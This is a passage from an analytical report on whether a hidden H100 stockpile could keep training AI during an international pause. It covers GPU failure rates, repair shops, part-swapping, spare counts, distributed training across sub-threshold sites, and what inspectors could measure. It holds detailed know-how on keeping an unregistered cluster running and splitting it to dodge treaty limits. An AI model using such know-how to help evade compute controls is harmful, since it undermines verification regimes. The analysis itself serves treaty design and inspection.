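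The origin of the replacement parts is unclear. Repairers in Shenzhen, a centre of the world's electronics trade, can easily buy ordinary regulators, capacitors and fans. But almost the only source of H100 processors, HBM stacks for finished GPUs and Nvidia's switch chips is other Nvidia hardware, so repairers probably take these from boards that are beyond saving. This works as long as different parts fail on different boards. If HBM causes most of the losses, the scrapped hardware will include many good circuit boards but few good GPUs.

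These firms probably wouldn't stay open during a pause that China had joined. Repairing restricted GPUs is as legal in China as selling them, yet the people who spoke to Reuters wouldn't give their names. Under a treaty like MIRI's, servicing unregistered chips could become a crime, and a shop that handles hundreds a month would be an obvious place to inspect. The owner of a hidden cluster would also have to move GPUs in and out of the site and trust outsiders to keep quiet.

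A large owner could avoid that risk by employing its own technicians. At a failure rate of 3% a year, they would receive about two faulty GPUs per working day, which a small workshop could probably manage. The owner would need soldering and X-ray equipment, a few servers for testing, and experienced staff. If China didn't join the pause, or enforced it weakly, the existing shops could continue to operate.

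Inspectors could use repair records to estimate the size of a hidden stockpile. A customer who sent in 40 faulty H100s a month would have about 16,000 GPUs if 3% failed each year, or about 5,300 if 9% did. The estimate is rough because the failure rate is uncertain, but it would distinguish a large cluster from a few servers.

### Running without Nvidia's support

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, its GPUs usually come with a three-year warranty, and customers normally get a replacement for a defective one, according to BNN Bloomberg's sources. The owner of smuggled chips therefore bears losses that a warranty would usually cover. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically."

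The same news report contains good evidence against that statement. It describes a dozen firms that repair restricted GPUs, some of which had been in use for years, which suggests that the GPUs can run without Nvidia's help. The economic argument is also weak, since a repair costs about a tenth of a GPU's price or less. Nvidia also has reasons to discourage smuggling, which it can't control and which damages its standing in Washington. Its statement is more convincing when applied to a newcomer with liquid-cooled racks than to a Chinese cloud provider with H100 servers.

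Software is unlikely to stop an H100 cluster. Nvidia offers its drivers and communication software as ordinary downloads, other widely used training software is open source, and an installed version keeps working without updates. The H100's software had matured for years by 2026, but newer chips are more vulnerable if support ends early. When developers began training Solar Open on Lablup's B200s in 2025, some programs failed because a common programming tool didn't yet support the latest version of Nvidia's software.

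Firmware, the built-in software of chips and drives, can cause problems that are harder to fix. In Meta's later job, a firmware bug locked solid-state drives so that servers could no longer write to them. On Delta, a small control processor inside the GPU stopped responding 2,136 times, and in over 99% of cases the GPU was unusable until staff reset it or rebooted the server. Firmware bugs are one known cause of these hangs. Only the manufacturer can properly correct such a bug, but operators can sometimes avoid it, for example by turning the control processor off, as Amazon's cloud business recommends.

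The owner can also test hardware without contacting Nvidia. IBM runs Nvidia's standard diagnostic program on idle GPUs because the program's most thorough test finds faults that lighter ones miss. IBM's own monitoring tool, Autopilot, is open source. These tools can show that a GPU is faulty, but a technician still has to find the broken component, and Nvidia doesn't publish full circuit diagrams of its boards.

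An owner without vendor support would also lose Nvidia's help in diagnosing faults. Nvidia was one of the five organisations that ran Lablup's cluster, and Lablup thanks Nvidia's Korean branch for hardware expertise and "driver-level diagnostics". Nvidia helped with the slow loading from storage, which delayed training for hours but destroyed nothing. Without that kind of help, the owner would mainly take longer to find faults. The permanent losses would come from being unable to get replacement GPUs and baseboards.

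Future chips may give Nvidia or governments more control over hardware after its sale. By July 2025, members of both American parties had introduced bills to require a way of checking a chip's location, and the Trump administration supported the idea. A renewable licence like the one Buterin proposes would go further, because a chip would stop working without fresh approval. Neither measure would affect an H100 that lacks the necessary firmware. If Nvidia added a location check through an update, the owner of a smuggled cluster could refuse it, but would also miss any bug fixes in it.

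## Calculate what is left after two years

To estimate what the stockpile could produce, an assessor has to combine effective training time with survival, the share of chips that still work on a given date. A dead GPU permanently lowers survival, while a crashed program only reduces effective training time.

### The two-year model

If the same share of GPUs dies each year and the owner gets no new ones, then after t years

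chips left = starting chips × (1 − annual loss rate)^t

Training adds up over the whole period, so the total depends on how many chips are working at each moment:

total training = sum over time of (chips left × peak rate × utilisation × effective training time)

With a loss of 9% a year, 0.91² or 83% of the chips are left after two years. But a chip that dies in month 20 has already done most of its work, so the average share at work is higher than 83%. If s is the share that survives one year, that average is

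(1 − s²) / (−2 × ln s) = (1 − 0.828) / (2 × 0.0943) = 91%

The next table applies this to 16,384 H100s with no resupply. The last column leaves out stops, so it shows only the effect of losing chips.

| Permanent loss | H100s left after two years | Share left | Training, as a share of the 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GPUs a year | 16,058 | 98% | 99% |
| 3.3% of GPUs a year | 15,320 | 93.5% | 97% |
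| 9% of GPUs a year | 13,568 | 83% | 91% |
| 2% of servers a month (pessimistic) | 10,089 | 62% | 79% |
| 5% of servers a month (pessimistic) | 4,784 | 29% | 58% |

*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned web page, reports eight row-remapping failures among 608 H100s in the Delta supercomputer over 146 days. In such a failure, the GPU can't replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one. This works out to 3.3% a year, which is close to the central assumption of 3% from the longer failure records and has the advantage of coming from H100s. With only eight failures, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.5%, and some of the affected GPUs may have remained usable for smaller jobs. The page also reports that none of the H100s had NVLink errors or dropped off its PCIe connection in that time, which suggests that memory causes most of the permanent losses.

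The two monthly rates are IBM's average and worst case for server crashes, which compound to 22% and 46% over a year. The estimates are pessimistic because they count every crashed server and its eight GPUs as scrap. The last row also assumes that all 24 months are as bad as IBM's worst.

The 9% is probably too high as well, because a restart fixes many faults. A restart fixed 73% of the errors at Alibaba, but *Leto* cites only 22.7% for 19 large jobs at ByteDance. Removing those shares from the 9% would leave an annual loss of 2.4% or 7%, respectively. This correction is rough, because the shares cover failures of all kinds and many of the remaining faults need only a reset.

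An assessor should also avoid counting the same event twice. The 9% comes from stops in Meta's Llama run, which also determine the run's effective training time. Treating the full 9% as permanent loss and then subtracting the stopped time understates the stockpile's capacity.

### What swapping parts is worth

The table assumes that every working GPU keeps training. But a server that loses one of its eight GPUs can't take part in a job laid out like Meta's, which splits each matrix eight ways. The owner can cannibalise one broken server, using its seven good GPUs to repair seven others. Without cannibalisation, the stockpile shrinks much faster.

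A server stays complete only if all eight of its GPUs survive. If 9% of GPUs fail each year, the chance that all eight last two years is 0.91^(8 × 2) = 22%.

| Annual loss | Complete servers left, parts swapped | Training | Complete servers left, parts never swapped | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 1,915 (93.5%) | 97% | 1,197 (58%) | 77% |
| 9% | 1,696 (83%) | 91% | 453 (22%) | 52% |

At 9%, swapping parts therefore adds about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or four times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Technicians would make seven moves for every eight dead GPUs, which comes to about 2,500 moves in two years, or roughly 100 a month. If each move took four hours, including testing, the work would need only two or three full-time technicians. Each move risks damaging a connector, but an assessor should still expect any competent owner to swap parts.

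The figures for servers without swapping also assume that failures occur at random. If failures cluster in a few bad machines, fewer servers lose a GPU. In the extreme case, the 2,816 GPUs that die at 9% would fill 352 servers, and the other 1,696 would lose none. Failures in general cluster in this way. They do so even after repair, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs. So 22% is close to the worst case.

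Software can also keep an incomplete server useful. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) propose in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* that a group with dead GPUs divide its matrices among its working GPUs, while the other groups keep the full number. The smaller group processes less text per step so that the others don't have to wait. The two kinds of group then store different slices of the model on each GPU, so the healthy group has to rearrange its gradients before the groups can combine them. In a test on two A100 servers, with one reduced to six GPUs, this rearrangement lengthened the whole step by less than 1%. An owner with good programmers and few technicians could use this method to avoid moving parts between servers.

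### Why 72-GPU racks are more exposed

In newer racks, one failure can idle more GPUs because more of them share each matrix. If a job divides its matrices among 64 GPUs, one dead GPU can idle the other 63. Arfeen and colleagues, a team that includes Nvidia engineers, calculate that when 0.1% of the GPUs in a 32,000-GPU cluster have failed, only 94% of the cluster remains available to such a job. As with servers, this is the chance that every GPU in a group works, or 0.999^64. With groups of eight, it would be 99.2%. Elsewhere the paper puts the loss at nearly 10%, but this calculation gives about 6%.

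A stockpile of 16,384 GPUs would permanently lose 0.1% of them in 11 days at a loss rate of 3.3% a year, and in four days at 9%. If a rack became useless as soon as any of its 72 GPUs died, fewer than 1% of racks would still work after two years at the 3.3% rate, and practically none would at 9%.

A sensible operator would run the racks differently, for example by training on 64 GPUs in each and keeping the other eight as spares. If 3.3% of GPUs failed each year, about 95% of the racks would still have 64 working GPUs after two years, and total training would be about 88% of the ceiling. If 9% failed each year, the average rack would run out of spares after 15 months, and total training would fall to about 60% of the ceiling.

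Another option is to train in groups of eight, as on ordinary servers. NVLink connects every GPU in the rack, so software can form a new group from any eight that work, without anyone moving hardware. The owner would lose some of the speed they bought the rack for. Arfeen and colleagues found that on 32,000 GPUs, utilisation relative to their baseline was 68% with NVLink groups of eight and 87% with groups of 32, but on 8,000 GPUs the difference was small. The cluster in the running example is between these sizes, so the loss of speed would probably be moderate.

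Their method also reduces the damage. In simulations with groups of 32 GPUs, dropping every copy of the model that contained a dead GPU slowed training by up to 12%. Redividing the matrices reduced the loss to 3%, and also giving the surviving GPUs in an affected group up to 30% more power reduced it to less than 1%. However, the simulations assumed that technicians returned failed GPUs to service within days, so no more than about 0.4% were out at once. If 3.3% of GPUs failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, the cluster would pass 0.4% within two months. The method would still help after that, but the published results don't show how much.

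Physical repair is also harder in these racks. A GB200 board carries two GPUs and a CPU, so replacing one dead GPU means moving at least two. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the owner would get 83% of the ceiling instead of 91% if the second GPU on each damaged board went to waste.

### How many spares would keep the cluster at full strength

To run all 2,048 servers for two years at a loss of 9% a year, the owner would need about

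16,384 × 0.0943 × 2 ≈ 3,100 spare GPUs

This is more than the 2,816 that would fail without replacement, because a full cluster always has more GPUs at risk than a shrinking one. At the Supermicro price of $31,000 per GPU, the spares would cost about $96 million. The owner would need 1,100 spares at a loss rate of 3.3% a year, and about 330 at 1%. Chance would change the first estimate by about 100 either way, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the loss rate.

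An owner with exactly 16,384 GPUs would get more computing over two years by running them all from the first day than by holding back a sixth as spares. Setting aside enough spares to cover losses of 9% a year would leave about 13,800 GPUs in the job, and a cluster kept at that size would yield 84% of the ceiling. Running every GPU and letting the cluster shrink as they fail yields 91%.

A small reserve of running servers is different because it shortens recovery. In *AIReSim*, Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026) simulated a job on 4,096 servers and varied the number of extra servers, the failure rates, the repair times and how often repairs worked. They conclude that 32 extra servers are enough, although the total they give implies 64. Either number is less than 2% of the cluster. So few are enough because nearly every failed server in the simulation returns to service, most after two hours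 and the rest after about two days. The simulated operator could also borrow 200 servers from other jobs.

The parameters in that simulation are hypothetical, and the permanent loss of many servers would change the result. In the running example, the reserve could be the servers left over after forming full groups. Meta's layout used groups of 16, so an owner with 1,915 complete servers could run 119 groups and keep 11 in reserve.

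### Three cases

The next table combines survival with stopped time. Utilisation stays at 40% in every case.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual loss of GPUs | 9% | 3.3% | 1% |
| Parts swapped between servers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average share of GPUs at work | 52% | 97% | 99% |
| Effective training time | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Total in two years | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
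| Multiple of Llama 3.1 405B's compute | 2.5 | 8 | 10 |
| GPUs in complete servers at the end | 3,600 | 15,300 | 16,100 |

The high case assumes 95%, the lower end of the 95 to 97% that Salpekar and colleagues report for Meta's later job. The other two cases assume a stop every 3.1 hours, as in the Llama run, and a 7% loss to saving checkpoints and repeating work. Recovery takes half an hour in the middle case, which gives 3.1/3.6 × 0.93 = 80%. In the low case it takes 3.3 hours, the median for Lablup's manual recoveries.

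Kokolis and colleagues offer a formula that covers all these losses at once. If a job has F failures an hour, needs u hours to restart and pauses for δ at each save, with an interval of T between saves, then

effective training time ≈ (1 − F × (u + T/2)) / (1 + δ/T)

For the middle case, with half-minute pauses every 14 minutes, the formula gives 77%, close enough to 80%. It holds only if restarting takes much less time than the cluster runs between failures. In the low case, where recovery takes 3.3 hours, it would give a negative answer, so the simpler ratio is needed there.

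Losing servers also reduces the share of time the cluster spends stopped. As the cluster in the low case shrinks from 2,048 servers to 453, the time between stops grows from 3.1 hours to about 14, so slow recovery matters less. Accounting for this raises the low case to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. However, an inexperienced team might not reach 40% utilisation. At 25%, the 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the table would fall to 5.9 × 10^25, which is still one and a half times the compute of the Llama run and almost 60 times MIRI's treaty limit.

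The totals show that breakdowns alone won't put a complete, working cluster of this size out of use within two years. They don't apply to a cluster whose owner never gets the network or the power to work.

### If the failure rate changes with age

The model assumes that a GPU is equally likely to die in any month. Engineers usually expect a "bathtub curve" instead, with many failures early on, a long flat stretch and a rise as parts wear out. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a paper on servers in space, writes the failure rate at age a as the sum of three terms:

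h(a) = h₀ + h_I × e^(−a/τ) + h_W × (a/η)^(β−1)

The first term is the constant failure rate. The second is the extra failure rate of new parts, which fades over a period τ. The third is wear-out, which rises with age if β is greater than 1. According to the paper, a constant rate fits chips only after the early failures have passed, and machines installed together can all wear out at about the same time.

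When the GPUs die matters little if the same number die within the two years. Suppose 17% die, as at 9% a year. The owner gets 91% of the ceiling if the rate is constant, 88% if most die early (a β of 0.5 in the standard Weibull model of lifetimes), and 96% if most die late (a β of 3).

Early failures also tend to show up during testing, before they can disrupt a long run. The BlueLM team cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring faults and excluding suspect machines. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type, where large jobs ran much longer between failures as the months passed. The cluster's software handled 43% of hardware failures without human help in March 2025 and 98% in July. Both teams were also improving their procedures, so it's unclear from their records how much of the gain came from weak parts failing early.

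Wear-out could matter far more if GPUs lasted only one to three years, as the unnamed architect quoted by Shilov claimed. If their average life were two years, with a β of 3, about half of the GPUs would survive a two-year pause. The owner would get 85% of the ceiling, because most failures would come late in the pause. But if the GPUs were already two years old at the start, the owner would get only about 30% of the ceiling.

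The records from Titan and IBM make such a short life unlikely. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) also reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, though she has an interest in saying so. Titan's data suggest when wear-out might begin. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* finds that lost connections between GPUs and their servers peaked when the GPUs were around 3.5 years old. Memory failures had two peaks, the first at about the same age, so they may have had two causes.

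If H100s aged like Titan's GPUs, a new stockpile would run for two years before failures peaked, but one already used for two years would reach that peak within the next two. An H100 smuggled in 2024 and used ever since would already have had about that much use if a pause began in 2027. Inspectors should therefore record when each chip entered service as well as how many chips there are.

### Faults that strike many machines at once

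The model also assumes that failures are independent, but Titan's resistor failures had a common cause. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that the resistors began to fail in 2016, about four years into the machine's life, because silver sulfide was corroding them. More heavily used GPUs failed more often.

Titan's operators could get new parts. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in the conference paper of the same name, report three rounds of rework on the GPUs, two of them on the mechanical assembly. Over nearly seven years, the machine used more than 30,000 GPUs to fill its 18,688 positions. The two main kinds of failure account for only 4,220 of the GPUs installed before 2016, so many replacements must have been preventive or had other causes. A cut-off owner whose H100s shared a defect like this could not get new parts, and could not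 have predicted the defect from averages for healthy clusters.

A cooling failure or an electrical fault could also destroy a whole row of servers, and the earlier this happened, the more training would be lost. Losing a tenth of the cluster on the first day would reduce the total training done over two years by a tenth, compared with a fortieth if the loss came after 18 months.

### Whether a small part could run out first

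A cluster could in theory stop because it ran out of a cheap part, and transceivers are an obvious candidate because it has so many. Published failure rates for network links differ widely. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an estimate based on an assumed average life of five years for each link between a network card and a switch. At that rate, about 6,600 of the running example's 16,384 such links would fail in two years. At Alibaba's rate of 0.057% a month, from *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, only about 220 would fail.

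The Llama run supports the lower number. If links had a five-year life, their failures alone would have stopped the run every 2.7 hours, but Meta recorded a stop caused by a switch or cable only about once every 37 hours. The five-year figure is an assumption for illustration.

An owner could probably cope even with 6,600 failures. Thinning the top layer of a full network to the ratio Meta used would free about 14,000 links and their transceivers. If 9% of GPUs are lost each year, stripping some servers to repair others would also leave 352 empty servers after two years, with 2,816 spare network cards and hundreds of fans, power supplies and memory modules.

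If the owner can swap parts freely between servers, the scarcest part determines the size of the cluster, so losses of different parts don't add together. If 17% of baseboards and 17% of GPUs had failed, the owner could still combine the working parts into 1,696 complete servers. Another part becomes the bottleneck only if it fails faster than the GPUs. The baseboard is the most likely bottleneck, since it was the main cause of crashes in IBM's cluster and has few sources outside Nvidia's own products.

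### Rough shipping and lighter use

There appears to be no published record of how many GPUs smugglers damage in transit. If 5% arrive dead and technicians swap parts, the owner loses 5% of all training. If technicians don't swap parts, even 2% dead on arrival would put about 15% of the servers out of action.

Gentler use might make GPUs last longer. Kokolis and colleagues found that Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often in one research cluster as in another, possibly because the first cluster's jobs strained them more. They don't publish either rate, and the workloads differed in other ways. If a lower power limit cut annual GPU losses from 9% to 3%, an owner who swaps parts would gain only about six percentage points of the ceiling. The lower limit would then be worthwhile only if it slowed the GPUs by less than about 6%. An owner who never swaps parts would go from 52% to 79% of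 the ceiling.

### Which assumption moves the result most

The next table starts from the middle case of 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Total in two years, 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Effective training time of 45% or 95% | 1.8 or 3.8 |
| Utilisation of 25% or 43% | 2.0 or 3.4 |
| Training starts six months late | 2.4 |
| Parts never swapped | 2.5 |
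| GPUs last two years on average, new at the start | 2.8 |
| The same, but already two years old | 1.0 |
| 5% of GPUs dead on arrival | 3.0 |
| Annual loss of 9% or 1% | 3.0 or 3.2 |

Effective training time affects the two-year total most, unless the claim about short lifespans is true and the chips are well used. The annual loss rate, which gets most of the attention, has little effect over two years if the owner replaces failed parts. A six-month delay in connecting the network or the power reduces the total more than tripling the loss rate does.

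Pattabiraman and colleagues reached a similar result. Only the time to recover from a failure and the time to fetch a server from another job had a significant effect, out of all the parameters they varied. They had expected more of them to matter, and they caution that a cluster with less slack might behave differently.

### What an inspector could measure

Effective training time is also relatively easy to observe from outside. When a run stops, the servers' power draw falls towards its idle level until training resumes. An ordinary meter that records 15-minute averages would show a three-hour stop as about a dozen low readings in a row, and a ten-minute stop as a dip in one or two. A few weeks of readings would show roughly how often the cluster stops and how long it takes to recover. The owner could hide the stops by running other jobs or pointless work on the GPUs, but either would use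 extra electricity.

Power readings are less useful for counting dead GPUs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each. At that rate, the running example's demand would fall by about 0.6 MW in the first year if 3.3% of its GPUs failed, and by 1.8 MW if 9% did. Hot weather can change a site's cooling load by that much, so the inspector would need to meter the servers separately from the cooling.

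Two visits six months apart would give a much better answer. In that time, the stockpile would lose about 270 GPUs at a failure rate of 3.3% a year and about 750 at 9%. A random sample of 100 servers would have about 13 dead GPUs at the lower rate and 37 at the higher, enough to tell the two rates apart. The inspector would have to run every GPU in the sample and record its serial number and position. Finding serial numbers in different servers on the second visit would show that the owner was swapping parts. As a precedent for frequent visits, Rahman cites the United States and Russia, which inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

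Rahman also considers financial and procurement intelligence well suited to finding hidden training. To keep a cluster at full strength, its owner would have to buy about 46 H100s a month if it lost 3.3% of its chips a year, or about 130 a month if it lost 9%. During a pause, few legitimate buyers would want loose H100 modules and matching baseboards every month.

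## Judge whether many small sites could replace one cluster

The owner could instead spread the stockpile over many small sites and train one model across them. MIRI's draft treaty would leave a site unregistered if it had up to 16 H100s, and at 16 per site the running example would fill 1,024 sites. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for the sites to train the way Meta's cluster did, but researchers have developed methods that exchange much less data.

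### How distant sites train one model

The main family of methods descends from DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Every site holds a complete copy of the model. It trains that copy on its own share of the text for H steps without contacting the others, then compares the result with the weights it started from. The M sites average their changes:

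average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (weights after H steps − weights at the start)

The sites apply this average to the starting weights, so all begin the next round from the same model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) notes that momentum, which carries forward part of the changes from earlier rounds, gives much better models than plain averaging.

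Exchanging data once every H steps cuts the traffic by a factor of H. DiLoCo's developers raised H to 500 with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In later versions, a site can cut traffic further by sending only its largest changes, in a few bits each, and adding whatever it left out to the next update. It can also send the model piece by piece while training continues, so that the GPUs don't wait for the connection.

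### What the sites lose

Between exchanges, the copies of the model diverge, and a late update corrects a model that has already changed. Rahman estimates that infrequent exchange wastes about 2 to 10% of the compute. Douillard's team tested a related problem by training a small model on eight groups of chips running at different speeds. Waiting for all eight groups at each exchange wasted 16% of the time. Merging updates as soon as any one group finished kept the chips busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait for the other groups raised the score to 37.0 with no idle time.

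Averaging many copies of the model wastes more compute than synchronising them rarely. Two copies can each find a good solution, but the average of the two can be worse than either, just as the midpoint between two valleys can be on a hill. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster, and 1,024 sites would need 3.9 times as much, so only about 26% of the compute at those 1,024 sites would be effective.

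Small sites also limit the model to 80 billion parameters, because each site has to hold a whole copy. To keep 1,024 sites busy for two years, the owner would have to train it on about 850 trillion tokens, 55 times as much text as Meta used. If 26% of the work counts, the result would be equivalent to roughly 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, based on standard formulas that relate a model's error to its size and training text. That estimate is before any allowance for repeated text. The same GPUs in one cluster have a ceiling of 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

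Pipeline parallelism, with each site holding some of the layers, would allow a larger model, but it needs far more data exchange than DiLoCo.

Splitting the cluster into a few large sites would lose much less output than splitting it into many small ones. Eight sites with 2,048 H100s each could hold any model worth training on that hardware, and by Epoch AI's estimate they would deliver two thirds of the single cluster's output. But each would draw about 3 MW, so an inspector would be much more likely to find it than to find a site with two servers.

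### What developers have demonstrated

The largest completed run of this kind appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model on 1.1 trillion tokens across an average of 17 sites, each with at least eight B200s. The sites computed for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, between exchanges of compressed updates. At that pace the run would have taken about 80 days. Rahman estimates that the run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eightieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

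The model is about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1% and Llama 2 scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. The two runs also differed in data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) thought people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

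Exchanges took about 70 seconds a round, so the GPUs computed for 94.5% of the time, though the B200s reached only about a quarter of their 16-bit peak speed while computing. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated connection limit of 500 Mbit/s. Each compressed update is about 2 GB, so a site would need ten minutes to download 19 of them at that speed. The numbers would roughly fit if the limit applied to each GPU instead of each site, but the run would then be weaker evidence that household connections are fast enough.

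Covenant-72B doesn't show that unregistered sites would suffice either. Each site had eight B200s, which have the computing power of about 18 H100s, so MIRI's treaty would have required every site to register. The organisers also had spare sites. On average, 24 were active for at most 20 places, and when one dropped out, another quickly took over. An owner who couldn't get more chips would not have a similar supply of replacement sites.

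Decoupled DiLoCo lets training continue when hardware fails. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains independently and sends its updates to a central program. The program merges whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to learners that processed more text. A learner that returns after a failure picks up the current model. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With eight learners, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a single training job that could continue on fewer chips after failures.

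The models in these tests had at most 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Such links are realistic between data centres, so the result is better evidence for what a few large sites could do than for what a thousand small ones could.

No later run appears to have used more compute than Covenant-72B, although some trained larger models. The table estimates compute at six operations per parameter per token.

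| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP |
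| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP |

The Orion-100B training run split its model into 16 stages, which ran on single A100s in five data centres. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports about 65% of the speed of a conventional cluster. The developers stopped the run after two days to save money, so it shows only that the system works.

Pluralis-8B is better evidence on training with unreliable participants. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training it for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run reached 63% of the efficiency of an H100 server. However, at one point in May the live dashboard showed Pluralis, the company that organised the run, supplying 92% of the computing power itself. The newest entry in the table comes from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*,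 which describes it as a systems test.

Two claims about larger models need caution. *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025) quotes researchers who say their method, DiLoCoX, can train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbit/s links. But 0G, which promotes DiLoCoX, calls it a framework and contrasts it with Covenant-72B, a model people can download and use. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a far larger model on the network that trained Covenant-72B, but the plan does not appear to have produced a finished model.

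Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but in December 2025 the largest were still about 1,000 times smaller than the leading conventional runs. It thinks bandwidth won't prevent much larger runs, but doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips this decade. Someone who already owns a stockpile of chips wouldn't have that problem.

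### What Rahman's simulation predicts

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a developer could train in two years on sites below the treaty's original threshold, with slow internet connections. Its efficiency figure is the share of the sites' computation that remains useful after losses from infrequent exchanges between sites, compression and averaging. A second correction accounts for models that are too small for the amount of compute used to train them. The last two columns show the equivalent amount of ordinary, well-planned training and the hardware cost.

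| Target | Efficiency | Equivalent ordinary training | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $31 million |
| GPT-4's compute, 2.1 × 10^25 | 26% | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B's compute, 3.8 × 10^25 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $441 million |
| GPT-5's compute, 6.6 × 10^25 | 42% | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $3.8 billion |

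At 37% efficiency, the sites must perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations to reach the first target. The higher efficiency in the last two rows is misleading because it leaves out the time chips spend waiting. In those rows, the simulated model is split across sites, and the totals imply that the GPUs do only about 7% of the arithmetic they could do in a cluster.

Adding $1.5 billion to the simulated $2.3 billion operation raises its useful training by only about a tenth, from 1.9 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The running example, in one cluster with a suitable network, would cost around $600 million and produce 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the middle case, which is about 17 times the useful training of the $2.3 billion operation for a quarter of the money.

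These figures extend far beyond what anyone has tested. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and extrapolated by factors of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. More cautious assumptions about splitting a model across sites would halve the result in a case with 2,000 sites. He also warns that the formula behind his correction for small models could err in either direction at this scale.

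Covenant-72B provided one independent check on Rahman's simulator, and its compression worked better than he had assumed. But it used at most 20 sites, so it barely tested the efficiency lost by averaging many copies of the model, which is the largest loss in most of his results. For the number of sites in his 10^25 FLOP case, Epoch AI's simpler rule gives an efficiency of about 50%, compared with his 37%.

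The most important prediction for MIRI's treaty is that scattered sites could exceed its limit of 10^24 FLOP. This prediction also needs the least extrapolation, because the limit is only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Rahman estimates that hardware costing less than $2 million could exceed it. The evidence that a scattered run could reach GPT-5's compute, almost 140 times Covenant-72B's, is much weaker.

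Besides the long training time, Rahman lists two assumptions that favour the evader: that the simulated developer never runs out of good training text, and that all sites finish their work at the same moment.

### Hardware failure across a thousand sites

Rahman argues that hardware failures at realistic rates don't change his conclusion. He points to the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama run and to methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which keep training without sites that are late or missing.

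He is right about the time lost to stoppages. At the Llama run's failure rate, a site with two servers stops about once every 132 days. If each restart takes a week, about 5% of the sites are down at any moment while the others continue. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of participants joined an exchange, and that it recovered fully once the researchers removed the failing machines. A thousand sites could therefore tolerate repair times that would ruin a single large job.

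The simulation by Douillard and colleagues doesn't cover permanent loss, because every failed chip returns after a delay. Rahman's results don't subtract dead chips either. The next table subtracts them for the running example, assuming no repairs.

| Annual loss | Dead GPUs per site in a year | Dead GPUs in total, first year | Sites with all 16 GPUs after two years | Average share of sites still complete |
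|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 160 | 742 (72%) | 86% |
| 3% | 0.5 | 490 | 386 (38%) | 64% |
| 9% | 1.4 | 1,470 | 50 (5%) | 32% |

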